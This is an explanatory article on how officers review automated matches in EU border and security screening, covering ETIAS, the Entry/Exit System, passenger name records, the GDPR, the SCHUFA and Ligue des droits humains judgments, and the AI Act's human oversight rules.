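# Human Review of Automated Matches in Border and Security Screening

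## Automated matches and the checks that follow them

In border and security screening, human review means that an officer checks a computer's report about a traveller before any authority acts on it. The computer compares information the state has received about the traveller, such as a name, passport number, photograph or flight booking, with a police database, a watchlist of people the authorities want to find or keep out, a store of faces and fingerprints, or a rule about which travellers count as risky. When the two correspond, the computer reports an automated match, which EU legislation calls a "hit".

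An automated match shows only that a traveller's details correspond to a record, a facial image or a rule. The record may belong to someone with the same name, the image may show someone else, and the rule may fit thousands of people who intend no harm. Because a match can stop someone from travelling, or lead to questioning and arrest, EU law requires a person to review many such matches before anyone acts on them. How much the reviewer can correct depends on the kind of match and when in the journey the review takes place.

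### Record, biometric and risk-rule matches

A record match comes from comparing written data with a database or watchlist. For example, a Daniel Costa born on 4 March 1988 might check in for a flight when a police database holds an alert for a Daniel Costa born on 3 April 1988. Software that required identical entries would miss the alert. Most matching software would report a match, because it allows for clerks swapping days and months and officials spelling the same Arabic or Cyrillic name in several ways. The traveller may be the wanted man, with his birth date mistyped in one of the records, or another man with the same name. A passport number is a more reliable basis for a match than a name because it belongs to one document.

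Biometric matching software converts a picture of a face or fingerprint into a string of numbers and calculates a similarity score between that string and a stored one. Two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, so no score proves identity. The operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, and no threshold eliminates both false matches and missed ones. A high threshold produces few false matches but misses people whose stored photograph is old or badly lit. A low one catches more of those people but also produces more false matches.

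The comparison can be one-to-one or one-to-many. When a traveller stands at an automatic passport gate, the camera compares her face with the single photograph in her passport chip, which is a one-to-one comparison. When police set up a camera at a station entrance and compare each passer-by with all the faces on a watchlist, they run a one-to-many search. The difference matters a good deal for errors. If $p$ is the chance that a single comparison wrongly reports a match, and the search covers $N$ stored faces, the chance of at least one false match is

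$$1-(1-p)^N$$

provided the comparisons are independent of one another (relatives and lookalikes make that an approximation). Take $p$ as one in a million. At the passport gate that error is negligible. In a search of 100,000 stored faces it gives a false match for about 9.5% of the people who are not in the collection at all. An operator who runs large searches therefore has to set a stricter threshold and accept that the system will miss more of the people it should find.

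A risk-rule match requires no record of the individual. The rule is a combination of traits that the system treats as a sign of risk. For example, a rule might cover men aged 18 to 30 who live in a certain city and have no current occupation, because earlier visitors with those traits overstayed more often than others. If a 22-year-old man from that city has just finished his studies and wants to spend a week in Lisbon, he would match the rule and the system would flag him.

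The EU plans to use rules of this type in ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, through which visitors who need no visa will have to ask for permission before they travel. Amanda Musco Eklund describes how the authorities would build the rules in Verfassungsblog's *Frontex and ‘Algorithmic Discretion’ (Part I)* (2022). The European Commission first specifies the risks, drawing on statistics such as abnormal rates of overstaying and refusal of entry. Frontex, the EU border agency, then turns these into "specific risk indicators", which combine data from the application form, including sex, nationality, city of residence, education and occupation. The legislators required the indicators to be targeted, proportionate and non-discriminatory but did not specify how to weigh the traits against one another, so Frontex makes the choices that determine who gets reported.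 Musco Eklund calls the outcome "algorithmic discretion", because the design of an algorithm then sets limits on official power that a legislature ought to set. She and other academics asked Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency responsible for the technical development of ETIAS, how the algorithm would work. The agencies refused access to the documents, citing public security and an ongoing decision-making process.

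"False" means one thing for record and biometric matches and something else for a risk-rule match. A record match or a biometric match is false when the record, face or fingerprint belongs to somebody else. That is a mistake about identity, and the right answer already exists at the time of the check. A place of birth, a second fingerprint or a better photograph can often settle it. (If the record does belong to the traveller but is out of date, the fault lies in the record, and comparing identities more carefully will not reveal it.)

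The 22-year-old's identity is not in doubt. He gave his correct age and address, and the computer compared his data correctly. The match is false only in the sense that he would have gone home on time, which nobody can know at the moment of review. If the authority refuses him, nobody will ever know, because he never gets the chance to leave when he should. Musco Eklund's Verfassungsblog article contrasts ordinary legal reasoning, in which an official establishes facts and applies a norm to them, with a risk rule, which infers a likely conclusion from a statistical correlation. An officer who reviews a risk-rule match cannot look up a fact that would prove the computer wrong. He can at most make his own prediction, using better information about the individual applicant.

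### An application through ETIAS

ETIAS is not yet running, so no one has reviewed a real match in it. This account is a prediction based on its rules, mainly those in *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), as originally adopted.

Elena Marković, an invented applicant, is 26, lives in Novi Sad and works in a bar. Serbian citizens can visit the EU for short stays without a visa, so she would have to apply to ETIAS before her trip. According to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, a Serbian news report, she would apply through an official website or app and pay €20 for an authorisation that lasts three years or until her passport expires. She would enter her personal and passport details, education and occupation, and answer a few background questions, such as ones about criminal convictions.

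The computer would then check her data against EU information systems, Europol data and Interpol databases, against a new ETIAS watchlist, and against the risk rules. If it found no match and she had answered no to the background questions, it would issue the authorisation without an officer seeing her application. AFAR, a travel magazine, reports in *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* that the official ETIAS site promises most applicants an answer within minutes.

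If the computer instead reported a match, her file would go first to the ETIAS Central Unit, an office at Frontex, which would verify the match by checking whether her data correspond to whatever triggered it. If the trigger was an alert for another Elena Marković, twenty years older and born in a different town, the Central Unit could discover the mistake and the application could go ahead. If the trigger was a risk rule, verification would presumably achieve much less, because the computer is unlikely to have made a mistake about whether her age, city and occupation meet the rule. The next office would have to judge whether the rule is a sensible guide to Elena.

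That office is the ETIAS National Unit of the member state responsible for her application. Its staff would have access to her application file, any linked files and every match that the computer had reported. The Central Unit would also have to tell them whether another member state or Europol had supplied the data behind a match in a database or on the watchlist, and name the states concerned. They would then have to issue the authorisation or refuse it. The European Parliament and Council prescribed a somewhat different task for each kind of trigger:

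| What triggered the manual processing | What the National Unit would have to do |
|---|---|
| A match in one of two specified database checks | Refuse |
| A match in any other database check | Assess the security or illegal immigration risk, then decide |
| A "yes" to a background question | Assess the security or illegal immigration risk, then decide |
| A match on the ETIAS watchlist | Assess the security risk, then decide |
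| A risk-rule match | Assess the security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk individually, then decide; never decide automatically on the match |

The explicit ban on automatic decisions appears only for the risk rules. The ban suits these matches, because an officer who refused Elena merely for meeting the rule would add nothing to the computer's report. In every case, the staff member who assessed the risk would have to record the result and justification in the file, and the system would log that person's identity, the time of each operation and the data that produced the match. These records could later show that an officer had opened the file and given a reason, but hardly how carefully the officer had considered the case.

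Elena would wait longer than most applicants. According to AFAR, the wait is up to four days for some applications, up to 14 if the authorities ask for more documents or information, and up to 30 if they ask for an interview.

Musco Eklund observes in Verfassungsblog that ETIAS is fully automated when it approves applicants after finding no match, but becomes a decision aid for officials when it finds one. Officers would therefore review only applicants whom the computer had already singled out.

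### Flight bookings and border gates

The screening of airline passengers follows a similar order, except that passengers do not apply for anything. Airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a national office called the Passenger Information Unit. The unit's computers compare the data with databases and with risk rules meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff review the matches and send those they accept to the police, border guards or another authority, which decides whether to stop or question the passenger, often relying on what the unit has sent. A passenger without a match may never learn that the comparison took place. In its 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains*, which Musco Eklund discusses, the Court of Justice of the EU described the PNR regime as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance.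 It also prohibited using self-learning systems in PNR risk rules if those systems can change the assessment process without human intervention or review.

Checks at a border gate happen faster, and with the traveller present. A reader sends the passport data to police and border databases, which can produce a record match, and a camera compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph. For non-EU visitors on short stays, border guards also use the Entry/Exit System (EES), an EU database of passport details, facial images, fingerprints, and dates of entry and exit. They can compare a returning visitor with her own file, one-to-one. If they find no file under her name or doubt her identity, they can search her biometric data against other visitors' files. After a match or a failed comparison, an officer looks at the screen, the passport and the person, and may send her to a second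 desk for a longer check. Police use face recognition at street checkpoints in a similar way. The system reports a match, and an officer on the spot decides whether to stop the passer-by. In both places the reviewer is usually the person who acts, or is close to that person, and can question the person being checked. The reviewer also has little time, because a queue is waiting or a suspect is walking away.

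A match has the opposite meaning at a passport gate, where it lets the traveller through. An officer steps in when the face and passport do not match. A false match benefits an impostor with a borrowed passport, and the officer may never look at him. Genuine holders suffer when the computer fails to match them because their faces no longer resemble the photograph.

### Missed matches

Apart from such identity checks, human review begins only when the computer reports a match. An officer can therefore correct a false match but not a missed one, in which the system fails to report a traveller it should have reported. The system can miss a match because a clerk misspelt a wanted man's name too badly for the software to connect the two entries, because a face scores just below the threshold, or because a dangerous traveller's age and occupation fit no rule. ETIAS would automatically approve such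 a traveller within minutes.

Human review can reduce the number of people whom the authorities stop wrongly, but it cannot increase the number of wanted people whom the system finds. If ten people on a watchlist pass through an airport in one day and the system reports eight of them, a perfect reviewer will confirm all eight, while a reviewer who dismisses one true match by mistake will confirm seven. Border guards also catch people through their own questions and observation, but that is a separate safeguard, and ETIAS would offer no equivalent for an application that produces no match.

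Operators can reduce missed matches only before human review, by lowering a threshold, loosening a name search or widening a risk rule. Each change sends reviewers more matches, and usually a larger share of them are false. An authority that relies on its reviewers to sort out the extra matches is assuming they can do it well.

### EES and ETIAS at the end of November 2026

The EES started gradually on 12 October 2025. On 10 April 2026, the Commission declared it fully operational in all Schengen countries, in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. By then the system had registered more than 52 million entries and exits.

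"Fully operational" is a slight overstatement. Long queues formed at some airports in the summer, and the rules allowed states to suspend fingerprinting at the busiest crossings until early September, according to the Ukrainian news agency's report *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (УНІАН, 2026). In October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked the states that had not completed the rollout to do so by the end of the year. In her letter to EU leaders, which Newsbomb's *Επιστολή Φον ντερ Λάιεν* summarises, she reported more than 204 million entries and exits, over 69,000 refusals of entry, and more than 1,750 cases of people whom the authorities considered a threat to internal security. Those totals do not separate out the refusals that began with an automated match, or count the matches that an officer looked at and dismissed.

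ETIAS has no start date. The EU first planned to launch it in 2021 and has postponed it several times. The most recent target was the last quarter of 2026. In *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*, Donmez (2026) reported for Anadolu on 12 August that the EU had dropped that target too, and linked the uncertainty to the technical problems and queues around the EES. УНІАН noted that the official site still listed no date as of 19 October.

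Since then, 2027 has become the working assumption for the ETIAS launch. Von der Leyen announced the year in her October letter, Kurir reports, while the Commission said it would set the exact date once all the necessary conditions were in place. Poland's government adopted its ETIAS bill on 10 November and reportedly expects a launch between April and June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. The latest report, TSN's *За в'їзд до Європи доведеться платити*, relays a Euronews article of 30 November and again gives 2027 without an exact date.

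УНІАН describes a transitional period of at least six months after ETIAS launches, during which applications remain voluntary, followed by a grace period for people making their first trip. If ETIAS starts in the second half of 2027, travellers will not have to apply before 2028.

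## What the law requires of a human reviewer

EU data protection law bars authorities, with exceptions, from leaving an important decision about someone entirely to a computer. EU legislation on PNR screening, ETIAS and artificial intelligence goes further and describes what a person must do between the automated match and the decision.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition, so an authority breaks the rule even if the person affected never complains.

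Three exceptions allow an authority or company to take a solely automated decision: when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when she has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises it. The authorising law must protect her, at least by giving her the right to have a human step in, to give her own view and to challenge the result. A legislature can therefore permit fully automated border decisions, and the automatic approvals in ETIAS would be an example.

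The GDPR does not cover most police work or the EU's own agencies, so other laws contain counterparts to Article 22. Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the police data protection directive, bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Article 24 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which covers EU bodies such as Frontex, repeats Article 22 almost word for word.

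A single trip can fall under all three data protection laws. Frontex staff who verified a match in Elena Marković's ETIAS application would work under the regulation for EU bodies. The National Unit that judged whether she might overstay would normally apply the GDPR. If she then flew to Lisbon, the Passenger Information Unit would screen her booking under the police directive, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains*, although the GDPR governs the airline that sends it.

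All three rules depend on the word "solely", but none defines it. In *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the Article 29 Working Party, the group in which the EU's data protection authorities then cooperated, wrote that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. On this view, an authority would not escape the ban by having an officer click "refuse" on each flagged application without opening the file, though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but lawyers commonly start from them.

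A border guard could fail this test in several ways. If his instructions require him to send every flagged traveller to the second desk, he lacks authority over that step. If nobody has taught him that lookalikes can produce high similarity scores, he may have authority but lack competence. A guard with both may still lack the time and information to assess a match, for example if he has twenty seconds and a screen that shows only a name and a red bar.

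An inspector can tell from the written instructions whether reviewers lack authority, and from the personnel files whether they lack training. Inattention is much harder to prove. An inspector can learn little from the rate at which officers agree with the computer alone. If 95 of every 100 matches are true, a careful reviewer confirms about 95, and one who never looks confirms all 100.

### When a decision draws strongly on a computer's output

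*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

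The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a score, and that calculating the score was plainly automated profiling. The remaining condition was that the score affect OQ significantly, which depended on what lenders did with it. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, whatever happens at the bank afterwards.

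The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had produced the score. Even if the bank had that duty, it generally could not fulfil it, because it would not know how the score was produced.

The same gap can arise at a border. Suppose the ETIAS Central Unit passes on Elena's file with a risk-rule match, and the National Unit refuses nearly everyone who meets that rule. An officer there signs the refusal, but Frontex chose the traits that led to it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the match could itself count as the decision, and the officer's signature would not exempt it from the ban.

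An authority could contest this analogy. SCHUFA's score reached the bank as the product of automated processing, whereas a Passenger Information Unit must review a match before passing it on, so what the police receive is partly a person's work. A passenger who relied on SCHUFA would have to show that the review had been a formality. It is also unclear what counts as "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the Court did not have to decide whether refusal in seven cases out of ten would be. Still, the judgment makes it a weak defence to show only that a human was involved, because a court can examine how far the computer's output determined the outcome.

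### The review duties in *Ligue des droits humains*

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court in July 2017 to annul the country's law on passenger data. It argued that the law covered too much data, subjected every passenger to systematic screening, kept the data for a disproportionate five years and indirectly restored border controls inside the EU. The government replied that the screening was an essential tool against terrorism and serious crime. Belgium had adopted the law largely to carry out the EU's PNR Directive of 2016, so the Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU, several of them about whether the directive itself violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

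The CJEU upheld the directive in June 2022, but only by interpreting it narrowly, and human review was an important part of that interpretation. The European Commission had reported that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches. The Court accepted that a system with this many errors could still serve its purpose, but held in paragraph 124 that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on whether the human check that follows works properly.

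The directive already obliged Passenger Information Units to review matches individually. The Court set out what this involves:

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Member states | Give the unit enough staff and equipment for its reviews |
| 203 | Passenger Information Unit | Review every match individually, whether a database or a risk rule produced it, to find false matches and exclude discriminatory results |
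| 204 | Passenger Information Unit | Withhold the match if the review yields no reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if there is reason to believe that the processing led to discriminatory results |
| 205–206 | Member states and the unit | Give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that practice is uniform |
| 207 | Passenger Information Unit | Document the processing, including the human review |
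| 208 | Police and other receiving authorities | Consider the reviewer's result and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's |
| 209 | Police and other receiving authorities | Ensure that both the automated processing and the review were lawful |

Paragraph 204 is the most demanding of these for the reviewer, who cannot forward a match merely because the computer compared the data correctly. For example, a man's route and last-minute cash payment might fit a rule meant to find drug couriers. A reviewer who checks only that the man booked that route and paid in cash has just repeated the match. The reviewer must also decide whether the booking gives reasonable grounds to suspect the man of a serious crime that has at least an indirect link with air travel. The CJEU made this decision a little easier by requiring the risk rules themselves to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating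 circumstances (paragraph 200). Its ban on self-learning systems also helps, because a reviewer might have no way to find out why such a system reported a match.

Checking for discrimination is harder still. A risk rule that never mentions ethnic origin can put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, and the Court held that the directive forbids this too (paragraph 197). A reviewer cannot see such a pattern in a single file. He would need to know whom the rule had flagged over several months and how many matches in each group had proved false. The unit may be unable to give him those figures, since the directive also prohibits it from processing PNR data that reveal ethnic origin. The Court required criteria that let reviewers detect discrimination, but did not explain how a unit should write them.

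The preference for the reviewer's result has a narrow effect. If the reviewer rejects a match, the unit should not forward it, so the police have no conflicting results to compare. The preference matters when a reviewer forwards a match with a reservation, for example that the passenger shares a wanted man's name and birth date but comes from a different town. The police then have to give priority to the reviewer's doubt, even if their screen displays a match. If the reviewer has wrongly confirmed a false match, the two results agree and the preference does not help the passenger. Even then, the police may not take an adverse decision solely because of the automated processing, and they have to check for themselves that the review was lawful.

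The Court required resources, guidance and support for reviewers, but it did not set a separate duty to train them, a minimum qualification, or a minimum time for each file. One could argue that reviewers need training to apply objective criteria properly. Belgium's law, as quoted in the judgment, requires the unit to validate a match within 24 hours of the automated notification.

The titles of two commentaries on the judgment, European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* and *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reflect how much the Court added to the directive. According to a third, published by Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court provided "an abundance of procedural safeguards" but left many questions open.

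National legislatures have been slow to turn these duties into rules that an officer can follow. Almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still called on member states to amend their PNR laws as soon as possible. The Board also warned against leaving too much to the human review. A unit should look for the link between an offence and air travel before it runs the automated comparison, and facts have to support that link, because a police officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough. The Board calls checking the link again during human review an "additional necessary safeguard".

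### Individual assessment in ETIAS

Article 26 of the ETIAS regulation is stricter about risk-rule matches than Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR allows a legislature to authorise solely automated decisions, but Article 26 bans automatic decisions about risk-rule matches without exception. An officer therefore could not defend an automatic refusal by saying that the law authorised the system to work that way.

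Article 26 requires an individual assessment but is much less specific than the CJEU about how to carry it out. A PNR reviewer needs a reasonable suspicion before he forwards anything, whereas Article 26 does not state how high the risk has to be for an ETIAS officer, or what evidence would establish it. It also does not require the officer to check whether the rule discriminates, although another article of the regulation contains a general ban on discrimination. If he refused Elena because she is young, works in a bar and lives in a city with many overstayers, the individual justification he has to record could therefore consist entirely of the traits in the rule.

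To make a real assessment, the officer would need information the computer had not already used, such as earlier trips from which Elena returned on time, or her reason for travelling. He could ask for documents or an interview. There is also a good argument that he should follow something like the criteria in *Ligue des droits humains*, because the CJEU derived them from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the ETIAS authorities. The counterargument is that the Court was interpreting a law about suspected terrorists and serious criminals, while ETIAS officers decide whether to let somebody visit.

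For the two database checks that lead to mandatory refusal, the officer has almost nothing to assess beyond whether the match is correct. Both checks use the Schengen Information System, the EU's shared database of police and border alerts. One looks for passports listed as lost, stolen or invalid, and the other for alerts that bar the applicant from entering. If the match is correct, the National Unit has to refuse. Its officer therefore lacks the authority to change the outcome, an authority the Article 29 Working Party considered essential. One can defend this by arguing that the real decision came earlier, when an official entered the alert. On this view, the human review in ETIAS protects applicants from mistaken identity, but someone with an unjustified alert would have to get the alert itself removed.

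### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for the tools that reviewers use. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, systems that assess the security or migration risk posed by people who want to enter the EU, and systems that identify people in border control. The list excludes one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so these duties don't apply to most passport gates.

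Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a reviewer should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. The reviewer should also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, or stop the system. The legislators named automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output without enough checking, and required systems to enable reviewers to remain aware of it. They largely assumed that awareness helps, and experiments on automation bias test whether it does. A separate article addresses the gap that the CJEU left on training by requiring the authority that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

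For remote biometric identification, such as a camera that checks each passer-by's face against a watchlist, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second officer who sees that a colleague has accepted the match may simply agree. But the Act's introductory recitals allow one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggest that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications.

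The requirement also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which authorities run most biometric searches of travellers. It does not apply in these fields where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government that wants to avoid doubling its checkpoint staff needs a legal basis for the exception, but it can create one in its own legislation.

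Some automated matches do not involve AI as the Act defines it. The recitals exclude systems that merely execute rules written by people. If Frontex statisticians settle on a fixed combination of age, city and occupation, and the ETIAS computer only checks who fits it, the authorities can argue that Article 14 does not apply. They can argue the same about a simple comparison of passport numbers, but the argument would be hard to make for a face recognition system.

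The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the high-risk list, including border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that fall under EU safety legislation.

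AI components of the EU's large databases, such as the EES, ETIAS and the Schengen Information System, have a separate deadline. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they have until 31 December 2030 to comply if the authorities put them into service before 2 August 2027. ETIAS might start before or after that date. Any AI in it would have more than three years to comply if ETIAS starts in the spring of 2027, but only a few months if it starts that autumn.

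### Whether review makes mass screening acceptable

All these duties assume that people can do the checking. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that the official keeps discretion, and some require the official's input to be meaningful. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for. The research he reviews suggests that officials often follow an algorithm's advice when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and that explaining the algorithm's output to them does not reliably help.

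Green argues that a promise of human oversight also does harm by creating a "false sense of security", which lets governments adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. Few people would accept a system in which police acted directly on PNR matches and were wrong about five out of every six passengers. Adding a reviewer makes the system lawful. If the reviewer does the job poorly, passengers are harmed by errors that the state promised to catch when it justified the system, and the agency can blame the officer who confirmed the match.

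Campaigners had a similar complaint about *Ligue des droits humains*. Statewatch acknowledged the new restrictions in *CJEU judgment on the Passenger Name Record Directive*, but objected that the ruling also legitimised PNR's "ongoing use as a policing tool". The digital rights network EDRi called the directive's survival regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022).

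The Court's position is stronger than this criticism suggests. The figure of five in six comes from the reviewers at Passenger Information Units, who rejected most of the matches their computers reported. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers approve whatever they see. The Court also didn't rely on review alone. It restricted the databases, the crimes, the flights and the storage of data, and it barred units from forwarding a match that raised no reasonable suspicion. Once a legislature has decided to screen passengers, removing the duty to review would leave passengers worse off, because the police would receive all the false matches as well as the true ones.

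But the fact that reviewers reject most matches does not show that they reject the right ones, and the Commission's figure does not show how many of the matches they accepted were also false. Green's argument is stronger here. The Court made the suitability of the whole system depend on review working properly, and therefore on how well people perform, but did not require states to measure that performance. Units have to document their reviews and use experience to improve their risk rules, but nobody has to test whether reviewers can tell a true match from a false one.

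Green's proposal would supply such a test. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say through democratic review. Nothing in *Ligue des droits humains* prevents a member state from requiring this, and a court that took paragraph 124 seriously could reasonably ask for the evidence.

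Green's argument applies most directly to risk-rule matches, because much of the research behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. There is less reason to assume that an officer will fail when he only has to compare birthplaces and passport numbers.

Francesca Palmiotto, a legal scholar, objects to the line between solely and partly automated decisions. In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), she examines how authorities use automated systems in migration, asylum and mobility. She finds that the legal definitions fit practice badly because many systems assist officials without replacing them. ETIAS approvals, for example, are automatic, but few applicants will want to challenge them. Officers would issue the refusals, which therefore appear to fall outside Article 22 even where a match had prompted them.

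Palmiotto proposes to complement the GDPR and the AI Act with a taxonomy of automated systems, which would help lawyers identify the fundamental rights at stake and the specialised law that applies. Lawyers using it would start with what the system does in the procedure. A risk rule that sorts visa-exempt visitors by city and occupation raises a discrimination problem, even if officers review the file afterwards. A face search that supplies evidence of identity raises an accuracy problem, and the person needs a chance to contest the evidence.

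The line she criticises still has some use. It is easy to apply to a system with no officer, and SCHUFA has extended the ban to outputs that virtually determine a later decision. It is harder to apply to the many cases in between. If National Units refused 60% of the applicants whom a risk rule flagged, Elena probably could not show that the match had decided her case, although she would have had a far better chance without it. She would have to rely on Article 26 and the law against discrimination instead.

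## What a reviewer needs to know about a match

Article 26 of the ETIAS regulation gives the National Unit access to every match in an applicant's file, but it does not specify how much information a match must contain. The reviewing officer might see a full entry from a police database or only two words on a screen. For the officer, meaningful transparency means having enough information to discover when a match is wrong.

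### What should be on the screen

| Kind of match | What the reviewer should see | What the officer could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The whole entry, including birthplace, passport number and any photograph | Whether the entry concerns this traveller |
| Record | How the authority that made the entry established the person's identity | How much weight a shared name or birth date can bear |
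| Record | Who made the entry, when and why | Whether the reason still applies, and whom to ask |
| Biometric | Both images, with their dates and quality | Whether the faces or fingerprints correspond |
| Biometric | The system's error rate at the threshold in use, and the number of stored images it searched | How often such a search produces a false match |
| Risk rule | The full rule and the data that met it | Whether the data are correct, and which traits led to the match |
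| Risk rule | The evidence behind the rule, with its date | Whether the risk is current and relevant to this applicant |
| Risk rule | How often the rule has been wrong | How much a match reveals about one person |

A reviewer needs to know the reason for an entry, which is easy to leave out because an officer can often settle an identity without it. A correct identification does little good if the entry should no longer exist. Canada's intelligence watchdog found such entries on the country's no-fly list, according to the Canadian news outlet CKOM. The official who reviews the listings for the minister had renewed those of six people "without having necessary grounds". The official had earlier decided to remove two of them and had no new information to justify keeping them. In a third case, the latest brief clearly indicated that the person did not meet the legal threshold. The other three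 renewals rested on grounds unrelated to the thresholds in the act. Checking these people's passports against the list would presumably have confirmed all six matches without revealing the problem.

Computer-generated entries can have the same problem. Before the EES launched, FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, warned that inaccurate or incomplete data could lead to law enforcement action against travellers, and asked authorities to set up systems for correcting and erasing data. For example, if a border post fails to register a visitor's exit, she will appear in the system never to have left. A reviewer who sees only the word "overstayer" has no reason to doubt it, but might notice the error if the file also listed her individual crossings, with two entries and no exit in between.

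An officer reviewing a biometric match needs to know the error rate of the whole search. A supplier may instead advertise the rate for a single comparison, which greatly understates the risk of a false match in a large collection. It is less clear whether the officer should also see the similarity score, because a high score can influence his own comparison of the images.

The error rate of a risk rule is harder to establish. For a rule about overstaying, the authority would have to follow up the people it flagged and admitted, and count those who left on time. It cannot do this for the people it refused. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 applicants, officers refuse 400 of them, and 30 of the other 600 overstay. The rule was wrong about 95% of those admitted. If officers refused the applicants who seemed most likely to overstay, the rule was wrong about a smaller share of the 1,000, but nobody can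 tell how much smaller. A reviewer should therefore see the number of refusals next to the error rate.

Authorities can compile at least partial figures. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada audited the Canadian border agency's automated passenger screening, it reviewed the agency's own reports on the "effectiveness and success rate" of its national security rules.

### One application, two officers

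Suppose Elena Marković applies to ETIAS and her file reaches a National Unit with a match labelled "security risk". The first officer sees her application and that label. He can confirm that her passport is valid and that she answered the background questions. He can also ask for documents, but he doesn't know which ones would help. A hotel booking would be useful if the worry is that she has no real travel plans, but not if it is that she carries drugs.

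A reviewer learns little about a match from the label "security risk". Belgium's law implementing ETIAS defines the term so broadly that it includes threats to public order, to internal security and to the international relations of a single member state, according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*. The Ligue des droits humains has challenged the law, and the CJEU must decide whether it respects the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified purposes.

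The second officer has the full list. Her screen shows that the match comes from a rule covering people aged 18 to 30 who live in Novi Sad and work in bars or restaurants. Frontex introduced the rule fourteen months earlier, after police in two member states arrested nine couriers working for a drug ring that recruited in the city's bars. Since then the rule has flagged 600 applicants. National Units authorised 570 of them, and police have linked one of the 570 to smuggling.

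The officer now has several things to check. Applicants pick their occupation from a fixed list of job groups, as Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022) note in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, so Elena may have chosen the wrong group. The police forces that made the arrests can tell the officer whether the ring is still active and what else the couriers had in common. If all nine had taken their bar jobs a few weeks before travelling, an employment contract showing that Elena has worked in the same place for four years would count strongly in her favour. If Elena started two weeks ago in the bar where the ring recruited, the officer would have good reason to ask for an interview, which the first officer would probably not think to do.

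The same label could instead come from a watchlist entry that Europol supplied after a witness in a fraud case mentioned the name Elena Marković. The entry might give the same birth year but no passport number or birthplace. The second officer would see that nobody had established this person's identity and would ask Europol for more information, while the first officer would not know that her identity was in question.

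Either officer could write a justification in the file. The first could do little more than repeat the label.

### Why the information may not reach the reviewer

An ETIAS officer should see more than a label, because Article 26 grants access to the match itself. Software will also be able to display the screening rules, since Article 33 requires the Central Unit to register them in the ETIAS Central System. But Article 26 does not mention the evidence behind a rule or its past errors, and Frontex has not published any indicators, so outsiders cannot judge whether a reviewer could understand them.

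This secrecy will probably last. The agencies refused Musco Eklund's request for documents on two grounds, public security and an unfinished decision-making process. Musco Eklund explains in Verfassungsblog that EU rules on access to documents do not allow the public security ground to be weighed against a public interest in disclosure. The second ground should at least weaken once ETIAS is running.

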